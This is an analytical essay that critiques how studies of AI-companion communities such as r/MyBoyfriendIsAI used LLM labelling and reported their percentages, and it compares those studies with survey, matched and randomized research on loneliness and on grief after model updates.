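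About 100 items are often enough for this test. For the Reddit study, three people would each label 100 posts on every question, which is little work compared with the rest of the project. Too few of those posts would involve net harm to settle that figure, but the test would probably expose a question that Claude consistently answered badly. It would also show how much the human coders agreed with each other. Omar and colleagues advise against relying on their test when human agreement falls below 0.2 on Krippendorff's alpha, since there is then little shared judgement for a model to match.

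### Three models instead of one

For the study of eight companion communities, Fabes had three models from different companies label every post: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Each model recorded whether the post concerned the writer's own relationship with a bot, what emotion the writer expressed and the main topic. Each also had to list the words that supported its emotion label, and software discarded any words that weren't in the post. A similar check would have suited the net harm question well.

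The final label was the answer that at least two of the three models gave. The paper is inconsistent about what happened when all three differed. In one passage such posts are flagged as unresolved, and in another they are given GPT-4o's answer. Every post in the results has a topic and an emotion, so GPT-4o's answer was presumably used.

| Question | All three agreed | Two agreed | None agreed | Average kappa |
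|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own relationship | 59.8% | 40.1% | 0.1% | 0.49 |
| Writer's emotion | 55.1% | 39.8% | 5.0% | 0.47 |
| Main topic | 49.3% | 40.9% | 9.8% | 0.60 |

Fabes says the kappas are moderate because one category dominates, which raises the agreement expected by chance. That can't be the main reason on the first question, where the final labels split 45% to 55%. Pairs of models agreed on only about 73% of posts on average, when chance alone would give about 50%.

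Fabes also labelled 125 posts by hand without seeing the models' answers, and agreed with the models on about 87% of the labels. Fabes deliberately included many posts on which the models had disagreed, so agreement on ordinary posts may be higher. But Fabes, the study's author, was the only human coder and revised the codebook after seeing the disagreements. Labelling a second batch of posts would have shown how well the revised codebook worked.

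About 2,200 of the 5,504 labels behind the 45% figure for posts about the writer's own relationship came from a two-to-one vote. Claude Haiku disagreed with the majority on 20% of posts. If all of those disagreements had shifted the share in the same direction, a study using Claude Haiku alone would have reported about 25% or 66%. They probably ran in both directions and partly cancelled out, but nobody can check this from a study with one model and no human labels.

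## What the percentages can and cannot show

The study's percentages would be easy to misread even if Claude had labelled every post correctly. Readers can avoid most misreadings by checking what a figure is a share of, how many posts didn't mention the subject, and whom the posters are being compared with. The first two are usually in the paper, though often several pages away from the sentence that people quote.

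### Posts and people

Pataranutaporn and colleagues counted posts, but they often write as if they had counted people. For example, they say that new users make up 5.0% "of the community", but that figure is a share of 1,506 top-ranked posts.

A member who writes ten popular posts counts ten times, so a few prolific and contented people could supply many of the posts that report a benefit. Repeat posting also raises the share of posts that leave a given question unanswered. If someone explains in one post how the relationship began and then writes nine posts about other things, nine of the ten count as not saying how it began.

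Counting members instead of posts would deal with both problems. The authors kept user IDs, so they could have grouped each member's posts, recorded whether any of them mentioned a harm or a benefit, and reported the percentage of members who did. Until someone does this, treating 10.2% of posts as 10.2% of users is a guess.

### The missing answers

Most posts don't touch on most of the questions. The authors call the ones that do "applicable" and give their number in a chart or in passing. Dividing by that number changes the results a great deal:

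| Question | Applicable posts | Most common answer | Share of all posts | Share of applicable posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the relationship began | 16.7% | Unintentionally | 10.2% | 61% |
| How long it has lasted | 44.0% | Over six months | 29.9% | 68% |
| Plans for the future | 30.2% | Continue | 25.8% | 85% |
| Net effect on the poster's life | 30.7% | Benefit | 25.4% | 83% |
| Effect on human relationships | 9.1% | Neutral or mixed | 4.0% | 44% |

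Neither of the last two columns shows what share of members each answer applies to, because the first also depends on how often people bring the subject up, and the second covers only those who chose to bring it up.

"My Boyfriend is AI" sometimes describes its percentages incorrectly. It calls 29.9% "the majority of users", which is true of the posts that gave a relationship length but not of the whole sample. It also says that 25.8% of users "expressing future intentions" meant to continue, but that figure is a share of the whole sample. This makes the members sound ambivalent, although 85% of those who expressed intentions meant to continue.

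Even 68% doesn't show that most AI relationships last. People who lost interest after a week had little reason to join the forum, and people in long relationships had more months in which to write a popular post. The authors see evidence of an enduring phenomenon, but a forum for people still in relationships could produce this figure even if most attempts ended early.

### How the relationships began

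Of the posts that described how a relationship began, 39% described an intentional beginning. That isn't rare, although the paper's overview says members' AI companionship "rarely begins intentionally" and its abstract says it "emerges unintentionally through functional use rather than deliberate seeking". The headline on Tremayne-Pengelly's article, which called chatbot love "often unintentional", was closer to the data than either statement.

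The part about functional use is even weaker. The 10.2% includes people who came for entertainment (1.8%) or out of curiosity (1.5%). Only 6.6% of posts (about 99) described a relationship that grew out of productivity tasks, compared with 6.5% (about 98) for all intentional beginnings.

"Intentional" is also a broad category. It includes people who wanted help with loneliness, grief or their mental health. Only 2.3% of posts described someone explicitly looking for a relationship, which is 14% of the posts that described how a relationship began. These figures are better evidence than the headline ones for the narrower claim that most of these posters weren't looking for a partner.

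Lee, Bo and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *Large Language Lovers*, the published version of *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT*. They interviewed 13 people with AI companions for 60 to 80 minutes each, and none reported setting out to form a romantic relationship. Three had started with practical tasks such as job applications, and four with creative ones such as writing and role-play. Most of the 43 survey respondents also said that companionship hadn't been their goal. The interviews are useful support because an interviewer can ask what someone meant. However, the interviewees were volunteers from the survey and TikTok, and the team had recruited survey respondents partly through r/MyBoyfriendIsAI.

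Both studies also depend on how people describe events afterwards. Pataranutaporn and colleagues noticed that newcomers repeatedly stress that they never sought an AI companion, and suggest that this lets members present themselves as rational people who happened to find love. Because outsiders mock the community, "I wasn't looking for this" is more comfortable to say, which may account for some of the 10.2%.

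Constanze Albrecht, a co-author of the paper, went further in her comments to Williams. "People don't set out to have emotional relationships with these chatbots," she said. If this is taken literally, 98 posts in the study's sample contradict it. She then said that such a relationship "could happen to all of us who interact with the system normally".

Albrecht's claim is about how many ordinary users end up in a relationship, which the study didn't measure. It started with people already in relationships and looked at how many had begun by accident. Suppose 1,000 people have AI partners and 610 of them began unintentionally. The study would report 61% whether those 610 came from 10,000 ordinary users, a risk of about 6%, or from 10 million, a risk of about 0.006%.

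She may well be right that it could happen to people who don't expect it, since it evidently has. But to learn how likely it is, or whether some people are much more susceptible than others, researchers would have to recruit people when they first start using a chatbot for work and follow them for a year or two.

### Single, or just not saying

The overview states that "72.1% of users are single" and concludes that AI companions mainly serve people without human relationships. In the detailed results, that figure covers posts whose writers "were single or made no mention of existing human partnerships". This category would include a married person who posts a picture of an AI companion without mentioning their spouse.

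Dividing by the applicable posts doesn't help here, because the authors counted these silent posts as applicable. Only the other 6.0% of the sample, about 90 posts, clearly said something else about human partners. They break down like this:

- 4.1% had a human partner who knew about the AI companion.
- 1.1% had replaced human relationships with AI.
- 0.7% were hiding the companion from a human partner.
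- 0.1% were using AI as practice for relationships.

Nobody can recover the number of single people from this. It could be most of the 72.1% or a small part of it.

Quite a few of the people whose posts don't mention a partner may have one. Lee and colleagues report that five of their 13 interviewees had human partners, although they list six in a later passage. Thirteen volunteers can't give a reliable percentage, but 38% or 46% is far above the 4.8% of Reddit posts that disclosed a current partner. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) cites a survey of 2,431 American adults aged 18 to 30, in which 15% of those who were dating, engaged or married regularly used a chatbot that simulated a romantic partner. The survey figure doesn't measure the share of chatbot users who have partners, but it makes it hard to treat AI romance as mainly for single people.

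Press coverage can easily lose this qualification. Futurism's *MIT Researchers Release Disturbing Paper About AI Boyfriends* explains that the 72.1% also includes people who didn't mention a human partner at all. Çıtak (2025), in *MIT studies AI romantic bonds in r/MyBoyfriendIsAI group*, includes the qualification in the body of the article, but the summary under the headline leaves it out: "72.1% report no human partner".

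Both articles then treated the 4.1% as a sign of secrecy. Futurism wrote that when members do date humans, "they're keeping their AI dalliances a secret". If anything, the data suggest the opposite, since about 62 posts described a partner who knew and about 11 described one who didn't. But people with a secret may be less willing to post about it, even under a pseudonym.

### Harms and benefits

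The study found that 71.0% of posts mentioned no negative effects, but the overview says that 71.0% of users "report no negative effects". A couple portrait with a one-line title mentions no harm, and neither does a moderator's weekly thread. Even among posts about a writer's own companion, Fabes found no emotional language from the writer in a third.

"My Boyfriend is AI" treats posts that don't mention an effect differently for benefits than for harms. When assessing net effect, it sets aside the 69.3% of posts that gave no basis for a judgement. If it had described benefits the way it described harms, it could have said that 74.6% of users report no net benefit, which would be as misleading as its description of harms.

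Among the 30.7% of posts that allowed a judgement, 83% reported a net benefit, 10% a net harm and 8% a mixture. Labelling errors are unlikely to reverse a gap this large, but the forum's preference for happy stories could account for much of it. Suppose that 60% of everyone who tries an AI relationship benefit and 40% are harmed. If those harmed were five to six times less likely than those who benefited to have a post in the sample, the ratio of benefit to harm would be roughly the published 8.5 to 1. The true figures may be very different, but the study can't rule out a 60/40 split.

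The balance is also much closer for effects on human relationships than in the net figures. Claude classified 3.1% of posts as describing improvement and 2.0% as describing damage, or about 47 posts against 30. Members may feel that a companion has improved their lives while their families are upset about it, and some of the quoted posts describe this.

The 1.7% of posts, about 26, that mentioned suicidal ideation need the most careful handling. The paper does not report whether suicidal thoughts came before or after users talked to their bots, but Futurism and Çıtak both described the figure as users who had such thoughts afterwards. The paper also quotes a post from someone who uses a companion to *prevent* suicide and self-harm, and readers can't tell whether Claude included that post in the 1.7%.

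### Compared with whom?

Pataranutaporn and colleagues acknowledge that their design "cannot establish causal relationships between AI use and reported outcomes". About 12.2% of posts credit a companion with reducing loneliness, but those writers may also have started therapy, changed jobs or found friends on the subreddit. Nobody knows how lonely they would have been without the companion. The same problem applies to the reported harms. The researchers don't always respect this limit, as when they write that risks "concentrate among vulnerable populations" without reporting separate rates of harm for vulnerable members and everyone else.

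Researchers can get closer to a cause without leaving Reddit. Aledavood, Zhang and Saha (2025) examined the posts of people who used companion chatbots such as Replika over time. They used propensity score matching, which compares users with non-users who had seemed about equally likely to take up the chatbot. They combined this with difference-in-differences, which subtracts the comparison group's change from the users' change. If talk of loneliness rose from 4% to 7% of posts among users and from 4% to 5% in the comparison group, for instance, the estimated effect would be

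(7 − 4) − (5 − 4) = 2 percentage points.

The findings were mixed. Users expressed more grief and focused more on other people, but they also used more language about loneliness, depression and suicidal ideation. This complicates the Reddit testimony about reduced loneliness but doesn't refute it, because someone who feels better may also write about loneliness more openly. Matching also can't remove every difference between the groups. For example, a breakup might lead someone both to download Replika and to start writing about loneliness.

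Random assignment solves that problem. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned 183 people to a companion chatbot or a control condition and found no significant effect on their social health or relationships after 21 days. A trial of this size could easily miss a small effect. The average result also may not apply well to r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, where Claude classified 42.2% of posts as showing moderate to high anthropomorphism, because participants who saw the chatbot as more human reported more impact on their interactions with family and friends.

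A larger trial shares three authors with the Reddit study: Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) followed 981 people over four weeks and more than 300,000 messages. They assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, time with real people, emotional dependence on AI and problematic use. In the revised version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, none of the assigned conditions had a significant main effect, but people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes.

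Participants in the trial chose how much to use the chatbot, and those who were already struggling may have used it more, so that last result doesn't prove that heavy use causes loneliness or dependence. Everyone in the trial had a chatbot, so it also can't show whether having one makes people more or less lonely. The result gives some reason to take the 9.5% of Reddit posts about emotional dependency seriously, but it neither supports nor weakens the claim about reduced loneliness.

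In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. The longer break reduced loneliness relative to the shorter one (β = −0.10, p = 0.03), and a difference remained two weeks after people resumed using AI. Participants who took the longer break also saw more people in person. The participants were much closer to the ordinary users Albrecht had in mind, since 84.4% said they used AI most often for productivity. But the trial measured loneliness and socialising, so it doesn't show how many of them might fall in love with a chatbot. It also doesn't show what would happen to someone who gave up an AI partner.

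A trial that made people give up their AI companions would be hard to justify, given how members of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI describe losing them, though software updates have unintentionally caused similar losses.

### Grief after model updates

The 2025 study can support some claims without percentages. For example, one credible account is enough to show that a person can grieve for a chatbot after an update, and the study contains many. One member applied for 13-hour shifts to pay for the subscription that would bring a companion back. Another kept diaries and repeated a daily ritual to carry a companion's personality from one model to the next. The study is at its best here because it records, largely in the members' own words, experiences that a survey writer might not have thought to ask about. It also provides hypotheses for others to test, and the idea that updates cause grief has had the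 most testing so far.

*Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a study of 54,861 posts from subreddits devoted to Replika and ChatGPT. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues compared posts from the 30 days before and after a major update to each chatbot. Replika removed erotic role-play in February 2023, and OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% for Replika and from 20% to 33% for ChatGPT. Posts expressing sadness and anger about a loss also increased. Among posts about losing an attachment, about 20% on the Replika forum and 15% on the ChatGPT forum also mentioned mental health.

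This is much stronger evidence that updates cause distress than the Reddit study's finding that 16.73% of posts fell under its theme of updates and loss, because each forum serves as its own comparison. But an update may bring in angry people who had never posted before, and some of the negative ChatGPT posts were probably complaints about a work tool. De Freitas also points out that the study measured language, not clinical symptoms, and that Reddit users aren't representative of the population.

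Lee and colleagues looked for a similar change within r/MyBoyfriendIsAI. They collected 2,464 posts and 39,403 comments by combining the top and new listings and then searching for more material from the same users, so their data isn't a full archive. Sentiment changed only slightly at the moment GPT-5 came out, but it had been getting more positive before the release and got steadily more negative afterwards. This makes it less likely that a brief outburst in August fully explains the theme about loss.

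Their results also qualify the 2025 abstract's claim that couple pictures and discussions of ChatGPT dominate the discourse. Posts sharing images and creative prompts fell sharply after the release, while posts about platform updates kept increasing. Two topics, model changes and ways to cope with them, made up 33.4% of the discussion. This doesn't mean that the subject's share doubled from 16.73%, because the categories differ and the later study includes comments. But the order of the six themes probably reflects a particular period rather than a lasting feature of the community.

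For *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn read about 800 posts from five companion communities, including r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, to understand why the same update upsets some people more than others. Two of the three also worked on the 2025 study, so this isn't a fully independent check. The researchers found that people who thought of the companion as a person tended to describe more intense grief. Those who believed the change could be reversed often got stuck trying to fix it, and those who ended the relationship themselves seemed to find more closure.

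They did more to validate their labels than the 2025 study had. Two researchers independently coded 500 random posts for whether they discussed the loss or end of a companion, and agreed on 97.2% of them (κ = 0.82). They used GPT-5 mini to find candidate posts, and its labels matched the researchers' final labels on 92.8% (κ = 0.65).

Their counts still need care. Across all five communities, the model flagged 28% of posts as being about endings, but it flagged only 13.6% of the 500 posts in the validation sample, where the researchers found 10%. A gap that large is very unlikely to be chance if both sets of posts came from the same pool, and the paper doesn't explain it. The model's 23% for r/MyBoyfriendIsAI (1,086 of 4,755 posts) is therefore weak support for the earlier 16.73%. The researchers read the posts before drawing conclusions about grief, so false positives have little effect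 there. They matter much more for the paper's figure of more than 80,000 posts about endings, since the hand-coded rate of 10% would imply about 31,000.
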